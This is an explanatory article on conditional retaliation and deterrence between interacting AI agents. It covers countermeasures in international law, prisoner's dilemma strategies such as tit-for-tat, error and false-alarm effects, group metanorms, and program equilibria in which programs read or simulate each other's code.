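# Retaliation and Conditional Deterrence among Interacting AI Agents

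## What a conditional retaliation policy is

A conditional retaliation policy is a rule, set in advance, under which one agent harms another or withholds a benefit from it if and only if the other takes a specified action. People and states have long followed such rules. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, can follow them too, and they increasingly meet agents that work for somebody else. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon interact. They add that an agent can serve its own user faithfully and still conflict with an agent whose user wants something different.

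Suppose two firms each run a purchasing agent, and both agents look up prices through the same supplier's service, which answers 100 requests a minute in total. The firms have agreed to keep to 50 each. Firm A's agent has been forwarding notices of bulk discounts to firm B's agent. Then B's agent starts sending 80 requests a minute, and A's agent has to wait for its prices. A's agent has instructions to stop forwarding the notices if the service's log shows B's agent above 50 requests in any minute, and to start again once B's agent has kept to 50 a minute for ten minutes.

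*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, a rate-limited service that many AI assistants share. The assistants make decisions too quickly and too often for a user to approve each one, so the paper treats the policy as the natural thing for a human to oversee. Overuse of shared services already happens. The paper cites crawlers that knocked small code-hosting sites offline while gathering training data.

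### The parts of the rule

A's rule has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a target, a severity, a duration and a way to return to peace. A may or may not have announced it. Lawyers have considered nearly the same list for states. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body, set out when an injured state may take "countermeasures", acts that would normally break its obligations but are taken in response to another state's breach.

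The trigger is the act that activates the rule. For a state, it must be a prior wrongful act, and for A's agent, it is the fifty-first request in a minute. If the trigger is vague, such as "if B's agent is uncooperative", A's agent has to decide during the conflict whether to retaliate. B can evade a narrow trigger, for example by opening a second account.

A conditional retaliation policy specifies how sure the agent must be that the trigger occurred and that B caused it. A log entry under B's name is good evidence. A slow response is poor evidence, since anyone on the service could have caused it. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye calls attribution "a matter of degree". He notes that many observers blamed Russia for a theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but by 2015 the US Justice Department had traced it to a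 criminal gang. According to the Commission, a state that retaliates based on its own mistaken assessment may have to answer for wrongful conduct.

Countermeasures may target only the responsible state, though the Commission accepts that some indirect harm to others is unavoidable. A's rule meets that standard, but if A's agent flooded the service with requests, every other customer would suffer along with B. Sometimes an agent cannot target a particular player. In the games that Willis and colleagues study, each player sees only how many others cooperated in the last round, so any retaliation falls on the whole group.

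The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* limits the severity of countermeasures by requiring that they be "commensurate with the injury suffered". They need not be of the same kind as the offence. The Commission rejected a same-kind requirement partly because it would favour a state willing to commit outrages that its victim should not copy, though it also thought a response in kind more likely to be proportionate. The choice of means matters for software too, because an agent with access to payments and email can answer an overused quota in many ways, most of them more harmful than the overuse. Escalation means that each response does more harm than the act it answers, or spreads to new means or new targets. A's rule already escalates slightly, because it answers overuse by a different means, silence about discounts.

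Duration and the way back are easy to confuse. "Withhold notices for a week" has a duration but no way back, because B can do nothing to shorten it. Under A's rule, ten minutes of restraint by B ends the retaliation, so its duration depends on B. The Commission requires countermeasures to be temporary, to be reversible as far as possible, and to stop once the other state complies. It also requires a prior demand and an offer to negotiate, the steps a programmer is most likely to leave out. If A never tells B about the rule, the rule cannot affect B's first decision to overuse the service. B can learn of it only afterwards, by connecting the missing notices with its own requests.

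### Deterrence, revenge, blocking and sanctions

Such a policy may or may not deter other agents. An agent is deterred when it refrains from an act because it expects retaliation to make the act not worth doing. Whether the rule on A's side deters B's agent therefore depends on what B's agent expects and what it stands to lose, which are the conditions specified in the theory of threats.

Revenge, by contrast, is harm done only because of what already happened, so compliance gives the avenger no reason to stop. The Commission draws this distinction when it describes countermeasures as "a form of inducement, not punishment". A program's rule can work like revenge without any grudge if the offender cannot end the retaliation by complying. The distinction is not always sharp, because a permanent penalty may deter offences precisely because it is permanent. Once an offence has happened, though,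 the continuing harm gives the offender no reason to behave better.

Blocking differs from retaliation when it only stops the overuse. If A's firm controlled the connection to the service and dropped only B's requests above 50, the overuse would fail, but B would be no worse off than if it had kept to its share. Nye calls this denial by defence and treats it as a separate means of deterrence from the threat of punishment. If A instead locked B out for an hour, the block would be retaliation, because B would lose requests it was entitled to.

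Finally, the supplier could suspend B's access under its terms of service. That would be punishment by a central authority with power over both firms. An agent that retaliates judges its own case, and the Commission warns that such self-help is open to abuse, especially when the parties are unequal. Some systems therefore require an authority's approval before a party retaliates, as the World Trade Organization does for proven breaches of trade rules.

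### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most research on retaliation between programs uses one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, where defection is the act that benefits one player at the other's expense. These are the usual payoffs, A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

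A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other averages 2.5 each per round, which is still less than they would get by cooperating. If the players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done, which makes retaliation possible.

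The table below lists the standard policies, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The last column shows how each policy plays against someone who defects only in the third round.

| Policy | Rule | Moves in rounds 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects in every round, whatever the other player does. | defect, defect, defect |
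| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. | defect, defect, defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's previous move. | defect, cooperate, cooperate |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat but lets a fixed share of defections pass, chosen at random. | probably defect, then cooperate, cooperate |
| Win-stay lose-shift (Pavlov) | Cooperates first; afterwards cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they did not. | defect, defect, defect |

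Always defect is not a retaliation policy, since it has no trigger, but people measure the other policies against it. Generous tit-for-tat lets a share of defections pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives a formula for that share, which is the smaller of 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one in three. (The entry's text gives 25%, which does not follow from its formula.) If generous tit-for-tat forgave more than that, less cooperative players would begin to earn more against it than they could against tit-for-tat.

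In the table, Pavlov makes the same moves as grim trigger. The other player went back to cooperating after its defection, so the two players' moves kept differing and Pavlov kept defecting. Two Pavlov players would recover from a single mistaken defection. Both would defect in the next round, and because their moves then matched, both would return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), attribute the policy's success in their evolutionary simulations to its ability to correct occasional mistakes and to exploit players who cooperate unconditionally. A test that uses one defection followed by steady cooperation therefore cannot distinguish a policy that never returns to cooperation from one that returns as soon as the other player defects in response.

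The game leaves out much of real retaliation. It has only two players, so neither can retaliate against the wrong one, and the only way to retaliate is to repeat the offence. A player who defects against a cooperator also collects 5, whereas real retaliation often leaves the retaliator worse off. The game does capture what triggers retaliation, how long it lasts and how the players return to cooperation.

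### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated game and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 63 programs and match lengths unknown to the entrants, and tit-for-tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated and returned to cooperation immediately, and was easy for other programs to predict. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which he wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, argues that this kind of reciprocity can become established among uncooperative players and then resist invasion.

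In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. A more elaborate related program by Otto Borufsen, which had ways to escape endless rounds of retaliation, won about 31%. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore likely but far from certain. It also depended on the other entrants, who knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many of whom wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues put the old entries into a field of 272 programs, Borufsen's ranked highest among them, at sixteenth, and tit-for-tat ranked lower. The tournaments show that a simple retaliation policy can do very well among players disposed to cooperate, but they give much weaker grounds for thinking that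 tit-for-tat is best in general.

### Where an agent's policy comes from

In the simplest case, a person writes the rule. Rapoport's tit-for-tat entry has a single working line, which sets the program's next move equal to the opponent's last one. A reader can work out what it will do after any history. Reading is less reliable for longer rules. Knight and colleagues found that the program ranked second in Axelrod's tournament never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves. On some machines, its moves against a new opponent could therefore have depended partly on how the previous one had played. Nobody knows whether this affected the original results, but a reviewer who read only the author's description of the program would have missed it.

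Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error toward a numerical reward, produces policies that nobody wrote by hand. In the tournament of 272 programs, trained policies took eleven of the top sixteen places. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such policies as "rather opaque", since it is hard to calculate what one would do at a given moment. Researchers can instead run a policy many times and count how often it answers defection with defection, but these counts are evidence only about the situations they tested. They can also examine the reward and the training opponents.

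A large language model can retaliate by following a rule set out beforehand or by choosing each move as the game goes along, and the difference matters for oversight. If it chooses move by move, a reviewer has no separate rule to read in advance, only the prompt, the record of moves and whatever reasoning the model wrote down. The reviewer then has to test the model repeatedly to find out whether it has a fixed policy at all. The model may also fail to see that its opponent is responding to its own moves, in which case a threat of retaliation won't deter it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, cite research from 2024 in which models playing move by move failed to notice that an opponent was copying them.

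The alternative is to have the model write the whole policy in advance, first in prose and then as code. In the 2025 study, models asked for a cooperative or neutral strategy mostly wrote rules that open with cooperation and then broadly follow tit-for-tat. Users can read such a rule, test it and reject it before any agent acts on it. They should also compare the prose with the code, because the two can disagree. In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues kept programs with faulty strategic logic as long as the code ran, to measure what the models actually produce.

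Wherever a policy comes from, we need to know whether it prevents harm and how much damage it does when it retaliates by mistake. Success is hard to observe, because an agent never carries out a threat that works. Nye notes that the catastrophic cyberattack on the United States that officials had feared since the 1990s had not happened, which might mean that deterrence worked, or only that such attacks are harder than they look. The effects of mistakes are easier to measure, at least in a game. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of intended moves at random in Axelrod's second tournament, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten.

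## Theory: when the threat of retaliation deters and when it starts a feud

A threat of retaliation deters B if B would lose more from the later retaliation than it gains by defecting now. With the payoffs in the previous section, B gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3).

Later losses count for less. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. At d = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Impatience lowers d, and so does the chance that the players will never meet again. If two firms don't mind waiting but their contract has a one in ten chance of ending after each round, d is 0.9. A firm whose agent can come back under a new name after every offence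 effectively has a d of zero, so none of the threats below would deter it.

### How much the future has to matter

Suppose A plays grim trigger. If B cooperates throughout, it gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). If B defects now, it gets 5 in this round. From then on A defects, B's best reply is to defect too, and B gets 1 a round. B does at least as well by cooperating if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d).

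Multiplying through by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) states the same condition more generally, rescaling the payoffs so that mutual defection yields 0 and defecting against a cooperator yields 1. Grim trigger then works if the payoff from mutual cooperation plus the discount factor is at least 1. Mutual cooperation yields 1/2 on that scale here, so d must again be at least 1/2.

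No other policy can lower this threshold. B can get at least 1 per round by defecting, whatever A does, so permanent defection is the worst punishment A has. If d is below 1/2, no threat made within the game will keep B cooperating in every round.

A shorter punishment deters only a more patient opponent. Suppose both players defect for two rounds after an offence and then go back to cooperating. B gains 2 now and loses 2d + 2d² later, so the punishment deters if d + d² ≥ 1, which is true when d is at least about 0.62. One round of mutual defection is never enough, because B loses only 2d, which is less than 2. With five rounds the threshold falls to 0.51, so punishing forever adds very little deterrence.

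Tit-for-tat retaliates for only one round, but that round's punishment can be more severe. If B defects once and then returns to cooperating, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the round when A retaliates. B gains 2 and loses 3d, so tit-for-tat deters it only if d is at least 2/3. If B instead planned to defect forever, tit-for-tat would deter it if d is at least 1/2, as grim trigger does. The single defection is harder to deter because B can restore cooperation after one bad round.

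All of this assumes that B knows A's policy. Suppose B is unsure whether A is playing grim trigger or always defects. If B cooperates first and A always defects, B loses one point, because it gets 0 instead of 1. At d = 0.9, B should still open with cooperation if it sees even a 6% chance that A is playing grim trigger. At d = 0.6 it needs a 50% chance, and at d = 1/2 it needs to be certain. A threat that is only just strong enough to deter an opponent who is certain of A's policy will therefore fail against one who has any doubt.

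### The folk theorem and credible threats

The general result behind these thresholds is the folk theorem, named for being common knowledge among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone had published it. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that they can jointly reach and that give each player more than it could secure by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure a payoff of 1 by itself. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a strong version that also covers players who randomise, even when the others see only the resulting moves and not the probabilities.

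The theorem shows that patient players can sustain cooperation at 3 each, but also that they can sustain much worse arrangements. Suppose A defects in three rounds out of five while B cooperates in all of them, and A threatens to defect permanently if B ever stops. A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. B would get only 1 after a breakdown, so it keeps cooperating if it is patient enough. The threat of retaliation sustains both this arrangement and equal cooperation, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

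The theorem also requires threats that a player would want to carry out. Once B has defected, retaliating can't undo the damage. If B can see that A would do better by not retaliating, B has no reason to believe the threat. Game theorists therefore use a stricter condition than ordinary equilibrium, called subgame perfection, which requires each policy to be a best reply after every possible history, including those that never occur when everyone follows the plan.

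Grim trigger passes because, once both players are defecting, a player who cooperates gets 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change how later rounds are played. The two-round punishment passes for the same reason.

Tit-for-tat is typically not subgame perfect, as Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007) note in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*. Suppose both players use it and B has just defected once. If A retaliates, B cooperates in that round, because A cooperated in the last one. B then copies A's retaliation while A copies B's cooperation, and the two keep alternating. A's payoffs from its first retaliation onwards are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − d²). If A lets the defection pass, both return to cooperation and A gets 3/(1 − d). Retaliating is at least as good only if d is 2/3 or less, but tit-for-tat deters B only if d is 2/3 or more. If the players are equally patient and d is above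 2/3, the threat of retaliation would deter B, but A would do better not to carry it out. At d = 0.9, for example, A gets about 26 by retaliating and 30 by forgiving. Even at exactly 2/3, tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, because after mutual defection either player would gain by cooperating once to restart the alternation.

This test misses a weakness of grim trigger, which is that both players would gain by calling off the punishment. At d = 0.9, two players in permanent defection can each expect 10 points, compared with 30 if they return to cooperation. Both would agree to return, and if B expects that agreement, the threat loses most of its deterrent effect. A short punishment leaves the players less to gain by renegotiating. The problem changes if a program can bind itself to carry out a threat, a case that has its own theory.

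A threat to retaliate is easy to believe when the punisher loses nothing by carrying it out. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) studied pairs of trained trading agents and found that retaliation took more from the deviating agent than that agent had gained by deviating. The punisher's average payoff was about what it would have been without retaliation. In the example of the two purchasing agents, A's agent loses nothing directly when it stops forwarding discount notices.

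A known final round undermines all these threats. Both players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to retaliate. Then nothing a player does in the round before can affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the chainstore paradox, after a version in which a chain tries to scare off rivals from one town after another. Fudenberg and Maskin's paper shows that if each player sees a small chance that the other has unusual payoffs, say because it likes retaliating, a long game with a known end can come close to the same range of outcomes as a game without one. Two agents on a fixed-term contract may cooperate for most of its length, although neither has a reason to cooperate on the last day.

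### Missed defections

So far A has noticed every defection. Suppose instead that A notices each one with probability q and starts grim trigger only if it does. B gains 2 by defecting. If A notices, B loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 2d/(1 − d) today. B is better off cooperating if

q × 2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, or q ≥ (1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.9, the later loss is 18, so A needs to catch only 11% of defections. At d = 0.6 it needs to catch two thirds, and at d = 0.5 it needs to catch them all. A milder policy needs better monitoring. If the punishment is two rounds of mutual defection, the loss at d = 0.9 falls to 3.42, and A has to catch 58% of defections.

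Here the repeated game reproduces a rule that economists use for single offences. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker assumed that a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For somebody who cares only about the average outcome, punishment deters if its probability times its size exceeds the gain. Deterring an offence that gains the offender 2 requires a penalty above 4 if the victim catches half of all offences, and above 20 if it catches a tenth.

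In Becker's model, whether those two penalties deter equally well depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 10% rise in the probability and a 10% rise in the penalty. The rare heavy penalty deters a risk-averse offender more, while the frequent light one deters an offender who likes risk more. Judges in Becker's time commonly held that certainty deters better than severity. Becker pointed out that if they were right, offenders must like risk, at least over the range of penalties in use. He cited studies of seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect.

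That finding can't be assumed to hold for software. The trading agents that Koulouris and Campajola trained had no penalty for variance in their reward, so their objective was risk-neutral, and on Becker's account certainty and severity should trade off one for one. That makes severity tempting, since a programmer can usually raise a penalty by changing a number, whereas better monitoring takes work. But the game limits how severe a penalty can be. Even under permanent defection, B loses only 18 at d = 0.9 and only 2 at d = 0.5. And a player already facing permanent punishment has nothing more to lose by offending again. Severe penalties also sometimes fall on a player who has done nothing.

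### Errors and false alarms

Errors turn tit-for-tat from a deterrent into a feud, in which retaliation continues after its original cause has gone. One mistaken defection between two tit-for-tat players starts the alternation described above, with each player answering the other's last retaliation. A second error may restore cooperation or tip both players into mutual defection, which lasts until one of them errs again. Over a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four combinations of moves. Imhof and colleagues note that the average payoff is then the average of the four payoffs, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, instead of the 3 that mutual cooperation yields.

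Making errors rarer doesn't help in the long run, because it lengthens both the spells of cooperation and the feuds. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The size of the loss depends on how long the players stay together. If d is 0.9 and each player errs in 1% of its moves, most games end before a feud does much harm, and two tit-for-tat players can still expect about 29 points out of 30. The figure of 2.25 applies to agents that interact thousands of times, as software agents easily can.

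Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity, which he showed need not invite exploitation. The limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat, one defection in three, comes from the same comparison of gain and loss as the thresholds above. If A forgives a share g of defections, B gains 2 from a single defection and loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − g. If B is very patient, it gains nothing overall by defecting as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The limit falls as B becomes less patient, to about 26% at d = 0.9 and zero at d = 2/3. When both players forgive one defection in three, an error leads to two retaliations on average before one is forgiven.

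Win-stay lose-shift recovers faster, after a single round of mutual defection. This makes it a poor deterrent, because a deliberate offender loses less in that round than the 2 it gained. It does worse still against a permanent defector, since it returns to cooperation every second round. The defector then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. In the analysis by Imhof and colleagues, win-stay lose-shift can hold out against defectors only if mutual cooperation yields more than that average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two are equal, and errors favor the defector. If each player errs in 1% of moves, an unconditional defector averages 2.985 a round against win-stay lose-shift, while two win-stay lose-shift players average 2.95 with each other.

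A small change in payoffs can change which policy wins. Imhof and colleagues simulated selection in a population of 10,000, where cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and gave the other player a larger benefit. Successful policies spread, and new ones appeared by rare mutation. With a benefit of 2, the population consisted of unconditional defectors 92% of the time. With a benefit of 2.5, it played win-stay lose-shift 97% of the time. When the simulation also included a generous tit-for-tat that forgave one defection in ten, the population played that policy 67% of the time at a benefit of 2. Ordinary tit-for-tat never won in the long run, but it helped win-stay lose-shift displace the defectors. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) found that tit-for-tat's success in Axelrod's tournaments also depended on the payoffs, as well as on the tournament's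 design and the measure of success. Anyone recommending one retaliation policy over another should therefore state the payoffs they assume.

Whether players move simultaneously or in turn can also affect which policies sustain cooperation. Players in the standard game move simultaneously, but two software agents will often act in turn. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* compares the two cases for policies that remember only the last round. The same policies enforce cooperation in both cases if players make no errors. If they do make errors, then when players alternate, win-stay lose-shift is no longer stable and every stable cooperative policy has to randomise after mutual defection.

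A player that recognises its own mistakes can do better. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* analyses a rule called TFT-ATFT, which plays tit-for-tat until it notices that it has defected by mistake, and then briefly does the opposite of what the other player did last. Suppose Alice defects by mistake while both players use this rule. In the next round both defect, then Alice cooperates while Bob defects, and then both cooperate again. Over the three rounds starting with the mistake, Alice's payoffs are 5, 1 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 5, so each gets 6 and they lose equally from the mistake. The rule is deterministic and doesn't expose either player to exploitation. However, it requires Alice to know that the error was hers, and she may not be able to tell this from a misread log.

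A false alarm, where A thinks it sees a defection that never happened, is harder to repair because the accused player has nothing to correct. Take grim trigger with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round. Assume that both players see the alarm and both defect afterwards, so that a player then has 10 points left to expect at d = 0.9. The value V of cooperating satisfies

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 10),

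which gives about 23.8 instead of 30. A fifth of the value of the relationship has gone to punishing offences that nobody committed.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. They make cooperation worth less, so B has less to lose, and B may be punished even if it behaves. The table shows the effect for punishments of different lengths, assuming d = 0.9 in every column of figures except the first.

| Punishment after an alarm | Lowest d that deters, with perfect observation | Defections A must notice, no false alarms | Defections A must notice, 5% false alarms | Value of cooperating, 5% false alarms |
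|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.62 | 58% | 68% | 28.4 |
| Five rounds | 0.51 | 27% | 37% | 26.9 |
| Permanent | 0.50 | 11% | 21% | 23.8 |

Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by two points, however long the punishment lasts. The choice of length depends on how many defections A detects. If A detects more than about 70% of them, it can punish for two rounds and keep most of the value of cooperation. If it detects just a quarter, the permanent threat is the only one in the table that deters, but it also does the most damage after a false alarm.

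### Retaliation in a group

When A cannot tell which member of a group defected, it can only withdraw its cooperation from everyone. That can deter in principle, because each player knows that its own defection would end the group's cooperation. But if each of twenty players errs in 1% of its moves, someone errs in 18% of rounds. Suppose the group plays grim trigger, and each player gets 3 a round under full cooperation and 1 after a breakdown. At d = 0.9, cooperation is then worth about 17.6 to each player, against 30 without errors. The group could agree to tolerate one defector per round, but then every member would want to be the one who defects.

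If players can identify the defector, they can punish it and spare the rest. With costly punishment, however, an agent must give up some of its own payoff to lower another's. Everyone benefits when defectors stop defecting, but only the punisher bears this loss, so each player would rather leave the punishing to others. Game theorists call this second-order free-riding.

Axelrod built a simulation of this problem in 1986. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilds it and describes it in detail. Each of 20 agents gets chances to defect. Defecting gives the agent 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Every other agent may see the defection, with a probability that varies between opportunities and that the potential defector knows. An agent that sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. Each agent has a "boldness", which sets how much risk of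 being seen it will accept, and a "vengefulness", its probability of punishing a defection it sees. After every four rounds, high scorers leave more copies of themselves and low scorers are removed.

If all 19 other agents punished every defection they saw, a defector seen by all of them would lose 171 points, so a gain of 3 would be worth the risk only if each observer had less than a 1.8% chance of seeing it. But vengefulness doesn't last. Punishing a single defector can benefit the punisher in this simulation, because selection works on relative scores and the punisher gives up 2 points to take 9 from a rival. When there are many defectors, the punisher alone loses 2 points for every punishment, and less vengeful agents overtake it. Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations had three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm should usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed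 this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations.

Axelrod's solution was the metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. In his second simulation, if an agent saw a defection and let it go, any agent that noticed could punish it. The punished agent lost 9 points, and the punisher again lost 2. All five runs ended with the norm against defection in force. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

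Using Axelrod's settings, Galan and Izquierdo also found the norm in force after 100 generations in almost every run, but over a million generations it usually collapsed. They argue that the norm's success removes the reason to enforce it. When boldness is very low, agents defect only if they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who sees such a defection is also unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so lenient agents do better and vengefulness declines. Once it has fallen far enough, defection becomes advantageous again. Tit-for-tat can decline in a similar way in a population without errors. Since nobody defects, unconditional cooperators do just as well, and their numbers can drift upwards until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. In both models, a threat that works is seldom carried out, so selection does little to preserve it.

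If this explanation is right, raising the reward for defecting from 3 to 10 should, oddly, strengthen the norm, because agents would then defect more openly and give enforcers more occasions to punish. Galan and Izquierdo tested this in simulations, and the norm held in almost every run.

Other changes to the model also undermined Axelrod's result. His payoffs allow an agent to lose up to 3,078 points in a single round for failing to punish, but gain at most 3 by defecting. Galan and Izquierdo cut the points lost by both the metapunisher and its target to a tenth, on the grounds that people rarely get as angry with a bystander as with an offender, and the norm collapsed quickly. The norm could collapse, too, under another reasonable method of choosing which agents reproduce. Galan and Izquierdo suspected that the norm depends on a single trait governing both kinds of punishment, since otherwise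 agents could obey the norm without losing points to enforce it. Norms still emerged in later simulations that separated the two traits, so this argument is weaker evidence against relying on metanorms than the long runs and the milder payoffs.

Neither of Axelrod's simulations lets a punished agent retaliate against its punisher. Suppose it could, with the same payoffs. A defection in his game gives the defector 3 and takes 19 in total from the others, a net loss of 16 to the group. Punishing it once takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher, a further loss of 11. If the defector then retaliates on the same terms, the two punishments together destroy 22, more than the original defection did. The exchange can still be worthwhile if it prevents several later defections, but each further reply destroys another 11.

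Counter-punishment also makes agents less willing to punish. An agent that sees a defection expects to lose 2 by punishing it, plus 9 times the chance that the defector strikes back. It will punish only if it expects to lose more by doing nothing. The average number of metapunishments for each failure to punish must therefore exceed 0.22 if defectors never strike back and 1.22 if they always do. Agents that impose metapunishments may also face retaliation.

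## Theory: threats between programs that can bind themselves or read each other

In an ordinary repeated game, a player using a strategy such as tit-for-tat may do better by ignoring a defection than by carrying out its threat to retaliate. A firm using a software agent can remove that choice by giving the agent's code to an outside host that will run it unchanged, so that nobody at the firm can call off the retaliation. The other firm can read the code, or run a copy repeatedly, to learn how the agent responds to each kind of offence, which is impossible with a human negotiator.

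These abilities also create new risks. An opponent with a private copy of a program can search for the largest offence it will not retaliate against. A program that cannot back down carries out a mistaken threat as reliably as a justified one. If nobody can inspect the code, a program's threats may be harder to believe than a person's. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, notes in its 2019 research agenda on conflict between AI systems that software lacks evolved signals of intent such as visible anger.

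### Programs that check each other's code

In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code as input. A very short program can sustain cooperation:

1. Read this program's code and the other program's code.
2. If the two are identical,
3. cooperate.
4. Otherwise, defect.

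Line 1 replaces the record of past rounds that tit-for-tat needs. Line 2 makes the trigger the other program's text rather than its past actions. Line 3 gives the reward for matching, and line 4 is the threat. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. B loses at least 2 in the same round, so the threat deters B even if B doesn't care about the future. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

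Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games, showing that programs can sustain the same range of payoffs as very patient players in a repeated game, including unequal splits. For example, A's program could defect at random 60% of the time while B's always cooperates, if each program is written to always defect when the other's code differs from the agreed text. Readable code makes such threats believable but doesn't determine what the players will demand.

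The test for identical code is fragile. One extra space in B's program makes both programs defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that a C++ version and a Python version would defect against each other. Two firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which already takes a good deal of cooperation.

A more robust program runs the other program and copies its move. If both players use the simplest version, neither program finishes, because each keeps running the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a version that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs play each other with ε at 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 programs on average. The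 last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate. Against this program, an unconditional defector gets 5 in one game out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. With these payoffs, no opposing program can average more than 3 as long as ε is at most one third, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat.

Other programs use proofs. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate with each other if the maximum is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which Critch extended to searches of limited length. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove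 the statement. Here, the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so it can prove that both programs cooperate.

DupocBot doesn't need its opponent to have the same code, and it never cooperates with a defector as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But it defects against a willing cooperator whose code is too complicated for a short proof, which probably includes most agents built on large neural networks. An agent's code also doesn't fully determine what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda gives the example of two robots that play by pressing buttons. Even a perfect proof about a robot's program doesn't show that the robot will press the button its program selects.

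### Language models as readers of code

Language models could replace the proof with a judgement. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. With the standard payoffs, such an interpreter can be fairly inaccurate and still deter defection. If A's interpreter never mistakes a cooperator for a defector, a program that cooperates gets 3. A program that defects gets 5 if the interpreter misses it and 1 if the interpreter catches it, so defecting brings no gain on average once the interpreter catches at least half of all defectors.

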